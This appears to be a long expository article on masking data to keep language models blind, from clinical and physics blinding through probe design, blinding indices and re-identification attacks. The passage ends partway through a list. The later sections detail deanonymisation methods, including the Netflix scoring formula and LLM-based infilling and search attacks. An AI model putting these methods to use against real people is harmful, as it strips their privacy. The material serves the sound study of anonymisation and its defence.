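# How well masked data keep language models blind

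## Blind analysis and the ways data are masked

Researchers who use language models to judge data often first hide details such as a company's name, a date, the author of a text, or the hypothesis under test. They want the model to judge only what it is shown. But language models are trained on much of the public record, and the remaining details may be enough for a model to work out what the researchers hid.

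Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tested trades on past news by having GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. Such tests risk look-ahead bias, in which a model "predicts" past outcomes that were in its training data. To reduce this risk, they replaced each company's name with "Blahblahblah". As they point out, this does little for a headline such as "Blahblahblah announces release of new iPhone", because most language models can identify the company as Apple.

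They therefore also looked up each company's products in a public Google database, up to twenty per company, and replaced those too. Some clues remained. The program removed "Xbox" from a headline about Microsoft but left "Halo Infinite", the title of a Microsoft game. It masked only the company that the question was about, so in a headline about merger talks between two chip makers, it masked Xilinx and left AMD. Anyone who remembers which company AMD bought can identify the masked company.

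The nonsense word is a *mask*, which is any change to data meant to stop a language model from learning a particular fact. That fact is the *target*, in this case the name Apple. The *reader* is the model that analyses or judges the masked data. *Identification* means that the reader correctly names the target from that data.

### Blinding in medicine, physics and psychology

*Blinding* means keeping a fact from an analyst or judge because knowing it could bias the result. *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* (Kaptchuk, 2011) tentatively traces the practice to exorcism rites of the late sixteenth century. In 1784 a commission under Benjamin Franklin tested Anton Mesmer's claim to heal by "animal magnetism". The commissioners blindfolded people and told them, sometimes falsely, whether they were receiving the treatment. People felt its effects when they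 believed they were receiving it and felt nothing otherwise. Between 1911 and 1914 Adolf Bingel gave 937 patients either diphtheria antitoxin or plain horse serum, in alternation, and he alone knew who had received which.

Modern drug trials still hide which treatment each patient received. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a reporting guideline for randomised trials, lists the people who may need blinding: participants, those who treat them, those who collect data or assess outcomes, and the analysts, who could otherwise pick favourable time points or drop inconvenient patients. A survey covering 200 "double blind" trials found 18 different combinations of people who had actually been blinded. The code is normally revealed at the end. In one protocol that *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reprints, only the supplier of the treatment and placebo packages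 knows the coding scheme, and discloses it after the trial is complete.

Some investigators also check whether the blinding worked. In *Effects of a structured physical activity intervention on mental health*, a trial with Chinese college students, the statistician worked on coded data until the primary analyses were complete, and the assessors then tried to guess each student's group. They were right 34.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. According to the CONSORT guidance, such tests are of doubtful value with patients and their doctors, who often know whether the patient got better and may guess the treatment from that.

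Physicists mostly hide the answer, because they usually know what value to expect and might keep hunting for errors until their result comes close to it, then stop. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005), looked for signs of this in past measurements of four quantities, including the neutron's lifetime. The measurements were closer to the averages at the time than to the values physicists later accepted. Chi-squared, a measure of misfit, was 131.2 against the averages at the time and 249.7 against the later values, with about 83 degrees of freedom in both cases. Klein and Roodman acknowledge that shared flaws in technique could produce the same pattern.

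A small bias can create a false result. Suppose a physicist passes 2,500 events through ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of the events that reach it. If the physicist sets the rules while looking at the result, and each rule keeps 1% too many events where a signal might appear, the surplus will be (1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2500 × 0.9¹⁰), or about 3 standard deviations.

The remedies differ with the experiment. Frank Dunnington, who published a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in 1932, asked his machinist to set an angle in the apparatus close to 340 degrees but not exactly there, and he did without the true angle until he had finished. Around 1990 the E791 team at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in search of a rare particle decay, closed off the region of the data where the decay would show up until they had fixed every selection rule. The KTeV collaboration, which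 studied particles called kaons, had its software report

hidden value = s × true value + C

with a random sign s (plus or minus one) and a random constant C that nobody on the team knew. KTeV removed the offset from its first result a week before making the result public. The interval was similar for the final measurement of the muon's magnetism at Fermilab: Lusiani (2025) dates the unblinding meeting to 20 May 2025, and Fermilab News' *Muon g-2 announces most precise measurement of the magnetic anomaly* (2025) carried the result on 3 June.

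Hiding the numerical result does not always keep analysts blind to it. The BABAR experiment could hide the value it was fitting by adding an offset, but anyone who looked at an ordinary plot of the decay times could still see the effect in the curves, just as a reader can infer a masked "Apple" from the word "iPhone". The collaboration therefore also flipped and shifted the times in its plots. Blinding corrects only the bias that comes from experimenters' expectations, not other errors such as a badly calibrated detector.

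In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called in *Nature* for wider use of blind analysis, as Stanford News (2015) reported. In psychology the method needs two parties, a data manager and an analyst. Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers describe an example in *Flexible Yet Fair*, a synopsis on Bayesian Spectacles, in which the data manager takes a table of students' maths scores and IQ estimates and shuffles the maths scores among the students. Any link between maths score and IQ is then due to chance, but shuffling preserves the spread of the scores and the relations among the other variables, which the analyst needs to choose a sensible statistical model. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) write in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* that the analyst receives the real data only after registering the finished analysis.

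### When the analyst is a language model

In all these cases the analyst has no other way to learn the hidden fact. Nobody has published which pill patient 17 took or the value of the offset C, so a physicist can know the entire literature and still be blind. But when a language model reads a masked headline from 2019, the hidden name and what happened next have been published in many places, and the model's training data probably include some of them. The mask therefore has to keep the model from linking the data to a record it already holds.

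Language models are hard to blind for two reasons. First, their training covers many subjects. A research team can look for a human analyst who has never heard of a given company, but a single language model has been trained on text about companies, genes and novelists. Second, that training has already happened. A trial office can lock away the treatment code, but nobody can easily remove a newspaper archive from a finished model. Retraining a model only on earlier text would solve this, but in 2023 Glasserman and Lin judged the repeated retraining that their test needed to be computationally infeasible.

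A single output also does not reveal how much a model drew on the data and how much on memory, as Cuccarese (2026) points out in *Epistemic Blinding*. Cuccarese gave a model a table of 100 genes and asked it to rank drug targets for colorectal cancer using the table alone. With the names visible, the model ranked the gene KRAS first and cited "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", although the table contained nothing about inhibitors. When the same row was labelled Gene_088, the model ranked it fifth. The wording revealed the use of memory in this case, but a model can rely on memory without mentioning it.

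A reader's *background knowledge* is whatever it can bring to the data from training or from search. The part that comes from training stops at the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain nothing. The version of GPT-3.5 that Glasserman and Lin used had a cutoff of September 2021, so it could not remember how a share price moved in 2022. It could still recognize Apple in a 2022 headline about iPhones, because Apple was selling them long before the cutoff. A model with a search tool can also look up what happened after its cutoff.

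### Targets and identifiers

Researchers try to hide different information depending on the task. Often they hide which company, gene or patient a record describes, along with the date. They may also hide which dataset a table comes from, or whose measurements it contains, because a model that recognises a well-known dataset may repeat published findings about it. When a model grades texts, researchers usually hide the author or a source label, since a model that knows who wrote an answer may base its grade on the name.

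The target can also be the hypothesis of a study. Klein and Roodman tell the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by pawing the ground. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody in the room knew both of the numbers to be added, and the horse could no longer answer. It had been responding to cues that people gave unknowingly. A reader that can tell which result the researchers hope for has a similar cue.

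An invented record will serve to show what masks do:

> On 14 March 2019 Tarnwick Dairies of Leeds, which has 2,300 employees, reported that quarterly revenue fell 12% to £84.6 million after a recall of its oat yoghurt.

The company's name is a *direct identifier* because it identifies the target by itself, as a stock ticker would. The city, date, headcount, revenue and recall are *indirect identifiers*, which don't identify the company individually but narrow the candidates when combined. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, calls them quasi-identifiers and advises agencies to ask whether someone could use them to pick people out even in data without direct identifiers.

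A few traits narrow the candidates quickly. Suppose there are 10,000 companies, of which one in 50 makes food, one in 20 is in Leeds and one in 10 has between 2,000 and 2,500 employees. If these traits are independent, 10,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 leaves one company, even before using the recall, the date or the revenue. Real traits overlap, so they usually narrow the list less than this, but a single rare trait can be enough for identification. Cuccarese notes that in colorectal cancer, a mutation frequency of 42% effectively identifies KRAS. NIST also tells agencies to ask whether another dataset would allow re-identification. With a language model, there nearly always is one, because its training data can be used this way.

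### Eight masks on one record

| Mask | The record afterwards |
|---|---|
| Deletion | On [removed] [removed] of [removed], which has 2,300 employees, reported that quarterly revenue fell 12% to £84.6 million after a recall of its oat yoghurt. |
| Consistent codes | On Date_07 Company_042 of City_03, which has 2,300 employees, reported that quarterly revenue fell 12% to £84.6 million after a recall of Product_11. |
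| Realistic substitutes | On 6 June 2017 Alderholt Creameries of Bristol, which has 2,300 employees, reported that quarterly revenue fell 12% to £84.6 million after a recall of its rice pudding. |
| Coarser categories | In the late 2010s a food company in northern England with 1,000 to 5,000 employees reported that quarterly revenue fell by 10 to 20% after a product recall. |
| Rescaled or ranked numbers | Company_042, 18th of 40 food companies by headcount, reported revenue of 88 (previous quarter = 100) after a recall of Product_11. |
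| Added noise | Company_042, which has 2,240 employees, reported that quarterly revenue fell 13% to £86.1 million after a recall of Product_11. |
| Paraphrase | A dairy producer's sales dropped by about an eighth over three months, to just under £85 million, once it had pulled a plant-based yoghurt from the shops. |
| General statement | A company's sales fell after it withdrew a product. |

Deletion can mean cutting the word, overwriting it with a repeated character such as XXXXXX, or replacing it with a keyword. A poorly chosen keyword can still identify the person. In an example from HL7's *De-Identification Profile*, which gives guidance for health records, replacing George Washington's name with PATIENT hides him, but PRESIDENT may identify him as well as his name would.

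If names are simply removed from every record, the reader can no longer tell that two reports concern the same dairy. A *consistent code*, a placeholder that stands for the same entity wherever it appears, preserves that link. Cuccarese collects every distinct name across all the datasets, shuffles the list and numbers it, so that Company_042 is the same company in every table, and keeps a key for turning the codes back into names. But a consistent code also lets the reader combine clues from all of a company's records, and identifying the company in one record identifies it in all of them. The CONSORT guidance warns of a similar weakness in trials. Using one fixed letter per treatment group is riskier than using a separate code per patient, because anyone who learns one patient's treatment may then know everybody's.

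Realistic substitutes keep the text fluent, and the reader may be unable to tell that it was altered. But a substitute has its own associations. If a company called Alderholt Creameries really existed, the reader could draw on its memory of the wrong company. NIST describes a related but more thorough method, the synthetic dataset, whose artificial records reproduce many of the statistical features of the originals. Researchers can develop an analysis on the synthetic data and then have the data's owner run it on the real data.

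Coarser categories mask a company by increasing the number of companies it could be. The number of companies in a band therefore matters more than the band's width, because even a wide band identifies a company if no others fall within it.

Numbers are often rescaled as z = (x − m)/s, where m and s are the sector's mean and standard deviation. If food companies average £60 million in revenue with a standard deviation of £30 million, Tarnwick's £84.6 million becomes 0.82. Cuccarese normalised company figures by sector because market value and sector together can identify most of the largest firms. However, rescaling preserves the shape of a series. Multiplying all of Tarnwick's quarterly revenues by the same secret number leaves the 12% fall unchanged. Ranking removes more information, since it keeps the order of the companies but not the distances between them.

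Adding random noise makes each figure slightly wrong but preserves overall trends, because errors with a mean of zero nearly cancel over a thousand records. Whether the noise hides a particular company depends on how close other companies' figures are. If only one dairy has revenue between £70 million and £100 million, an error of £1.5 million won't hide which dairy it is.

Paraphrasing changes the wording of a text but keeps most of the facts. It is useful when the wording would reveal what is being masked, as with an author's style or a sentence the reader has memorised. Some researchers have a model rewrite a text repeatedly until a model can no longer name the company it describes. Paraphrasing does little to hide the company if the text mentions an event that was in the news, such as a yoghurt recall.

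A general statement removes nearly everything that could identify Tarnwick, but it also has the largest *information loss*, the relevant evidence that a mask removes along with the target. Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers quote the astronomers Conley and colleagues, who wrote in 2006 that the goal of a blind is to "hide as little information as possible while still acting against experimenter bias". By that standard, the general statement in the last row of the table is a poor mask for most purposes, because a reader cannot tell from it whether the company lost a tenth of its sales or half in the recall.

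## What counts as identifying masked data, and how it is measured

If a language model works out that Company_042 is Tarnwick Dairies, the mask has failed, but this spoils the analysis only if the model also recalls something about Tarnwick that is not in the data and that memory changes its answer. Identification, recall and use are separate events, and each can happen without the next.

### Identification, recall and use

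A model can identify the company behind masked text even when it has no memory of what happened next. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, bundles of masked headlines, each covering one company's news for a month. For bundles from after the cutoff, it named the right company 38 times out of 133, although it could not have remembered what those companies' shares did next.

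Recall may also have no effect on the answer. Suppose the reader recognises Tarnwick and remembers that its sales recovered by the summer. That memory doesn't change how far revenue fell in the reported quarter, which is 12% either way, but it could change a judgement about whether the report is bad news for investors. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task *future-invariant* if training on later events would not change the model's answer. They count extracting names, dates and reported numbers as future-invariant, but not judging sentiment or risk, or making forecasts.

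People show the same gap between knowing and acting. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) asked women in two fertility trials to guess whether they had received a real procedure or a sham. Of the women who had the real procedure, 64% guessed correctly and 13% wrongly, so the blinding had largely failed. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how the women timed intercourse or how often they broke the trial's rules.

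A language model can use what it remembers without identifying anyone. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call it optimistic, while one also trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might call it negative. Masking the housebuilder's name would not prevent this. An identification rate can therefore overstate or understate the damage to an analysis.

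### Inference from clues and memory of the text

A model may recover a hidden name by combining clues with general knowledge or by recalling the passage word for word. The difference matters when choosing a mask, because paraphrasing works mainly against recall of the wording. Inference from clues also works on text written after the model's training cutoff.

The *name cloze* tests a model's memory of a text by having it fill in a deleted name. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) designed the test in *Speak, Memory* so that clues in the passage would help little. They took 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens (words or parts of words) long and contained one character's name and no other names. One of the researchers tried the test and got nothing right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have scored 0.6%. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's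 Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first Harry Potter book, but under 3% on Pulitzer Prize nominees.

The older model BERT provided a check because the researchers could inspect its training data. It scored close to zero on almost every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which they found in that data.

Results for newer models are harder to interpret. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) used passages from about 100 scientific papers from late 2020, which they assumed were in the training data, and about 100 papers from after the models' cutoffs. With every name masked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly filled in 45.8% of the names in the older papers and 36.2% in the newer ones. GPT-4o scored 39.5% and 31.6%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 24.2% and 22.3%. The gaps suggest that the stronger models gained more from having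 been trained on a text. However, the gaps are uncertain with so few papers, and the newer papers may contain less familiar names.

More important for masking, these models recovered about a third of the names in papers they could not have seen. When Janicki and colleagues masked only one name per passage, GPT-4o filled it in correctly for half of the unseen papers. These passages were longer than those in *Speak, Memory* and often contained other names, so they offered more clues. When such a model fills in a name correctly, we learn that the name was recoverable, but not that the model remembered the passage.

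### How a probe is built

In a *probe*, researchers show a model the masked data and ask it to name the target. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), they tell the model "You are omniscient" and ask for its best guess at the company's ticker, name and industry, as well as the text's date, even if it is unsure. They accept the masked text at this stage only if the model gets both the company and the date wrong. Requiring a guess matters because a model that is allowed to decline can appear blind even when it could guess the target.

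Open answers like these are closest to what a reader could do unprompted, but researchers have to decide what counts as correct. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) removed the drug from descriptions of registered clinical trials and scored guesses at several levels of detail. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, named the drug's class 45% of the time and the exact drug 21%. The descriptions still included the disease, the kind of patient and the outcome measured, which often imply the type of drug. A mask that hides the exact target can still reveal its type, which may be enough to bias an answer.

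Multiple-choice answers are easier to score, but the options can add clues. In another test, Janicki and colleagues showed models a passage from a paper alongside three paraphrases of it, and asked which was the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly for 92% of the older papers, against 25% by chance. But it also did so for 82% of the papers published after its cutoff, so it could evidently tell an original from a paraphrase without having seen either before.

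The amount of data makes a large difference. GPT-4o identified the largest companies from about 8% of single masked headlines, but from 56% of monthly bundles of them. A probe on single records will therefore underestimate how well a reader can identify companies in a dataset where consistent codes link all of a company's records.

Researchers also have to choose the attacker, the model that tries to identify the target. Using the reader as the attacker tests what that reader can recognise, while using a stronger model leaves a margin of safety. Koyun's attacker was weaker than one of the study's readers, the larger Claude Sonnet 5, which may identify more of the drugs than the attacker did. If the reader can search the web, the attacker should be able to search too, because one query about an oat yoghurt recall could identify Tarnwick whatever the model's training cutoff. The probe should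 also run in a separate session from the analysis, because asking "which company is this?" might prompt the reader to identify a company that it would otherwise have treated as a code.

### What to compare the score with

A *chance baseline* is the score a guesser would get on a probe without reading the masked data. Suppose researchers mask 200 reports from 50 food companies, and one company, Brackwell Foods, issued 60 of them. Given the list of companies, a model names the right one for 64 reports, or 32%. That is well above the 2% expected from picking companies at random, but only slightly above the 30% a guesser would get by always naming Brackwell.

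| Comparison | Expected score | What 32% would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the 50 companies | 2% | The mask fails badly |
| Always answering "Brackwell" | 30% | There is no clear sign of identification |
| Random choice between the right company and two matched distractors | 33% | The model recognises the type of company at most |
| The model's own guesses, shuffled among the reports | 7% | The reports reveal something about the company |

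Random choice is too weak a baseline, since a model can score far above 2% just by guessing Brackwell, which is often in the news. But the 30% baseline can hide real identification, because the model's 64 correct answers may be spread across many different companies.

Shuffling accounts for how often the model gives each answer. If it answered "Brackwell" 20% of the time and spread its other guesses evenly, the shuffled guesses would be right by chance about 7% of the time (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7/49). If it had always answered "Brackwell", the shuffled score would have been 30%. Koyun used this method, scoring each guess against a different, randomly chosen trial. The chance scores were 2% for the drug's class and 1% for the exact drug, so the actual scores of 45% and 21% were far above chance.

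Matched distractors, wrong answers that share the target's visible traits, set a stricter standard than a chance baseline. If the product, region and size in each report fit three companies, guessing from those traits alone will score 33%. A model's score of 32% is therefore no evidence that it recognised anything more specific, although the reports still leak enough to narrow 50 companies to three.

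The choice of baseline also matters with real data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 7.53% on single headlines about the largest companies. That is more than five times the 1.41% expected from random choice, but only slightly above the 7.01% that always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored.

### Blinding indices from clinical trials

Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they ask people to guess who received which treatment. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare the standard ways of scoring the guesses. The Bang index is calculated separately for each arm of a trial:

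Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The blinding index runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is ideal. In one trial, cardiologists guessed whether an initial reading came from an AI system or a human sonographer. For the 1,740 AI readings, they were right 557 times, wrong 427 times and answered "don't know" 756 times, so the index was (557 − 427)/1740, or 0.07.

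The James index covers both arms together:

James index = ½ × [1 + D + (1 − D) × (O − E)/E]

Here D is the share of "don't know" answers, O is the share of wrong guesses among those who guessed, and E is the share of wrong guesses expected by chance. The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 if everyone guesses at random and 1 if everyone answers "don't know". The cardiologists scored 0.68.

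The James index transfers poorly to language models because it depends heavily on "don't know" answers. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) reports that 29% of patients at one hospital and 72% at another answered "don't know" in the same trial. With a model, the share would depend largely on whether the prompt requires a guess. The index can also give good and bad blinding the same score. It is 0.5 if half the people in each arm guess correctly and half guess wrongly, but also if half guess correctly and the rest answer "don't know".

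The Bang index can be misleading when people favour one answer. In an acupuncture trial, 33 of 44 patients who received real acupuncture thought it was real, as did 36 of 45 who received a sham. The Bang indices were 0.50 and −0.60, although the two groups answered similarly. Petroff and colleagues instead subtract the share of the sham group who thought their treatment was real from the same share of the real group, which gives 33/44 − 36/45 = −0.05, close to the ideal of 0.

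This simpler index works when a model has two possible targets, such as whether a person or an AI wrote an answer. A model that labels 90% of both kinds "AI" will be right about most of the AI answers, but its index will be 0 because it cannot tell the two kinds apart. Petroff and colleagues see no easy way to extend the index beyond two arms. With 50 companies, comparing the model's guesses with shuffled guesses serves much the same purpose.

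Patients may guess their treatment from whether they got better. Researchers can avoid this problem with a model by questioning it before they show it any results, but this helps only if the results are not already in its training data.

### When a probe finds nothing

Suppose a model gets none of 200 probes right. If the true identification rate is p and the probes are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. At 95% confidence, researchers can therefore rule out only rates above 1.5%. A rate of 1.5% would still mean about 150 companies identified in a dataset of 10,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 probes with no hits. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for AI stock trading, tested each of ten models on 200 masked combinations of stock and date, so 200 is a realistic number of probes.

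The limit is higher if the probes overlap. If the 200 reports come from only ten companies, and the model recognises a company in either all its reports or none, the researchers have effectively tested ten cases and the limit rises to 26%. The sample also has to resemble the data the reader will analyse, since a model's failure to recognise small companies is no evidence that it would fail to recognise Apple.

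A score of zero can be suspicious. A model choosing at random from a list of 50 companies would get four of 200 right on average, and would get none only about 2% of the time. The researchers should check whether the model refused to answer or used a format that their scoring program could not read.

### Why a failed probe is not proof

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no number of failed probes can prove that a mask works. Their argument, which concerns forecasts about the past, has four premises:

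1. A mask works only if the model gives the same answer to the masked question as it would have given had its training stopped at the date of the data.
2. Knowledge of later events can affect the answer through many channels, including the company, the industry and the state of the economy.
3. A probe tests only some of these channels, with particular prompts.
4. A correct identification shows that a channel is open, but a failure leaves the other channels untested, and a different prompt might have succeeded.

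Researchers therefore also need a theoretical reason to think that no channel is open, and they cannot solve the problem by discarding every record the model identified and treating the model as blind to the rest.

The conclusion about failed probes is sound, because a model can fail to name the housebuilder in the housing example and still be influenced by the 2008 crisis. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues go too far when they treat successful identification as proof that the mask has failed by the standard of the first premise, since a model can name a company without this affecting its answer. They acknowledge that, for a stable pattern such as the market's reaction to earnings surprises, researchers can argue that identification would make no difference.

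Their evidence for another channel is also weaker than they suggest. They reduced headlines to masked general statements and asked GPT-4o which of five industry groups each company belonged to. It was right for 62.4% of statements about consumer companies, where random choice would get 20%, but for only 5.9% of those about health companies, which suggests it often answered "consumer" by default. Their figures give an accuracy of about 25% across all five groups, while always choosing the largest group, "other", would have scored 52%.

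A failed probe supports only the claim that an attacker with this ability, prompt and data identifies the target at no more than a certain rate. If the attacker is at least as capable as the reader and has the same records and tools, the reader is unlikely to exceed that rate, because nobody has asked it to identify the target. To find out whether outside knowledge changed the answers, researchers have to compare the answers given with and without masking. Cuccarese had a model pick the top 20 drug targets for each of four cancers from the same data, once with gene names and once with codes, and on average 84% of the picks were the same.

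## How re-identification attacks work

Privacy researchers were matching anonymous records to names long before anyone probed a language model. They wanted to show that the records were unsafe to publish, and in doing so they worked out how many clues an attacker needs and which clues help most. Language models can now identify people from ordinary text by following the same steps.

### Matching two tables

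In the 1990s the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and family members. The records had no names, and the agency believed they were anonymous. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both tables contained ZIP code, date of birth and sex, so she could match them. As Sweeney recounts in *k-anonymity* (2002), William Weld, the state's governor, was one of six people on the voter list with his birth date. Three of the six were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so a medical record with those three values appeared to be his.

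Sweeney had estimated from the 1990 census that these three details were probably unique for 87% of people in the United States. Weld's identification is less certain than it looks, because a voter list omits adults who have not registered, and one of them could have shared all three details with him. An attacker who uses an incomplete list can therefore find a unique match that is wrong. Barth-Jones (2012) critically re-examines the case in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* and writes that the voter list only "purportedly" identified Weld.

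Sweeney proposed *k-anonymity* as a defence. It requires every combination of indirect identifiers in a table to occur in at least k records. The data's owner can do this by removing details or making them coarser, for example by replacing birth dates with birth years. Sweeney's example is a table of 11 patients with k = 2. Two of the records describe Black women born in 1965 whose ZIP codes begin with 0213, so nobody can tell from those details which record belongs to which woman. But both women have hypertension, so anyone who knows that a woman of that description is in the table learns her diagnosis.

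The defence can also fail if the attacker knows something that rules out one of the k records. It requires the owner to know in advance which columns an outsider could match, which Sweeney acknowledges is not always possible. Narayanan and Shmatikov add in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008) that k-anonymity fails on tables with thousands of columns, such as shopping histories. Hardly any two people have similar records in such a table, so making the records look alike would destroy most of the data.

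### How clues combine

Suppose an attacker knows that a masked report comes from one of 500 firms, which fall into 11 equal sectors and 10 equal size groups. If the report reveals the firm's sector and size, about 4.5 candidates remain (500 × 1/11 × 1/10). A random pick among them would be right about 22% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random pick among all 500.

Privacy researchers often measure identifying information in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one firm out of 500 takes about 9 bits. The firm's sector supplies 3.5 bits and its size 3.3, which leaves 2.2 bits, or about five firms. One more clue that split the remaining firms into five equal groups would leave about one firm.

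This multiplication assumes that sector and size are independent, meaning every sector has the same mix of small and large firms. If one sector is banking and its roughly 45 banks are split evenly between the two largest size groups, knowing that a firm is a bank in the largest group leaves about 23 candidates. But if just one bank is small, knowing that the firm is a small bank identifies it. Even so, with equal groups like these, any dependence between sector and size raises the average number of candidates.

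### Scoring imperfect matches: the Netflix data

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Exact matching like Sweeney's works poorly on such data because an attacker may know a few films that a colleague watched, but only roughly when, and may misremember some of them.

Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore gave every record a score for how well it fitted the attacker's information:

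score = Σ w × (e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30)), where w = 1/log(n)

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. For each film, r is the gap in stars between the attacker's information and the record, d is the gap in days, and n is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A small mistake in the attacker's information lowers the score slightly but does not rule the record out. Films with fewer ratings count for more, so a film with 100 ratings has 2.5 times the weight of one with 100,000.

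The attack accepts the best-scoring record only if it leads the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reports no match. The attack needs this margin because Netflix published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the target might not be in the data. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a target's record and ran the attack again, it usually reported no match.

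An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's movie ratings could single out that person's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68% of records. For the other 32%, the attacker still needed about 3 bits of information, enough to choose among eight candidates. These figures come from simulated attacks in which the researchers drew the attacker's information from the records themselves. But the researchers also identified the records of some real subscribers from public reviews on the Internet Movie Database.

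Language models improve only a little on this method when the data are tidy and the clues plentiful. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on pools of 1,000 Netflix subscribers, giving the models general instructions instead of a formula. With eight imprecise ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 99.0% of the time, against 98.8% for the best version of the classical method. With only two ratings, GPT-5 scored 79.2% and the classical method 56.0% to 60.2%, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%, because it often did not narrow the candidates to one. More significantly, models can also attack documents that have no columns to match.

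### Filling in masked text

*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes an attack that restores the masked words in a document one at a time. A search program first picks 100 background documents that resemble the masked text. A second program cuts them into passages and chooses those most likely to contain the missing words. If the mask hides the German city where someone was born, a passage about Aachen might be useful. A language model then reads the passages and fills the gap. Each restored word helps the model fill the next gap, until no masks are left.

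The attack recovered up to 80% of the masked items in Wikipedia biographies, but only when the unmasked biography was among the background documents. The table shows the share of masked items that a small language model restored exactly.

| Background documents | Wikipedia biographies | European court rulings | Synthetic clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0.8% | 18.3% |
| General knowledge | 7.7% | 11.3% | 18.9% |
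| The same, plus the originals of other masked texts | 9.8% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
| The same, plus the original of this text | 80.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |

Even the 11.3% for court rulings came from a test that favored the attacker, because the general documents included three articles about each case, which a language model had written for the experiment.

Restoring the masked words from general knowledge also did little to reveal the person. Charpentier and Lison trained another model to rank the 127 people in the court rulings by how well they fitted each text. With the masks in place, the right person was in the top ten for 28.3% of the rulings, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. This rose to only 31.5% after the attack had filled the gaps from general knowledge, but to 61.4% when the original rulings were available.

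The table's first row also applies to a blinded reader with no documents to search, except that this reader may have seen the original in training. How much this helps depends on how well the reader memorised the text. The small model here recalled little, whereas GPT-4 did far better on famous novels in the name cloze test.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, then tested two improvements to the attack on the European court rulings, using a different language model. One addressed the order of the guesses, since an early mistake can lead to errors in later guesses. They ran the attack in several orders, added up the probabilities the model gave each answer, and kept the answer with the highest total. With the originals available, this restored 48.7% of the masked items, compared with 36.8% to 44.7% for any single order.

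The other improvement was a version of the model that reasons step by step before it answers. This helped mainly when the answer was already in the documents. Combined with the voting, it reached 57.2%, though it took about 25 times as long to run. With only general knowledge, reasoning raised the voting result only from 14.5% to 15.3%.

### Swiss court rulings, 2023

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) had earlier found a similar gap between models with and without the right documents in *Anonymity at Risk?*. They first tested models on Wikipedia biographies with the person's name masked. Given the first 1,000 characters of a paraphrased biography, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of people. The scoring was lenient, since the model had five guesses and "Max Orwell" would have counted as correct for George Orwell. Paraphrasing gave little protection, as the best open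 models averaged 35% on the original wording and 33% on the paraphrases.

The models did far worse on 7,673 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The court knew the real names and checked the plausible guesses. The only correct name came from two small models trained on legal text. But this is weak evidence about the stronger models of the time, because the researchers gave GPT-4 only 50 of the rulings, and it kept answering that the person was not in the text instead of guessing.

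For seven other rulings, the researchers had themselves identified the person from newspaper reports. They collected about 100 related articles per case and mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people when a search program gave it the most relevant passages, although it gave the full name only once. No single article was enough, so the model had to combine details from several.

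Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal for the vast majority of rulings, at least for now. Their conclusion depended on how much work it took to find the right articles. By 2026, models with web search could find them on their own, so the low success rate from 2023 is no longer a good guide to what an attacker can do.

### Searching among thousands of people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, adapted the Netflix attack to ordinary online posts. Their version has four stages:

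1. **Extract.** A model condenses a person's posts into a short profile, such as jobs, places and interests.
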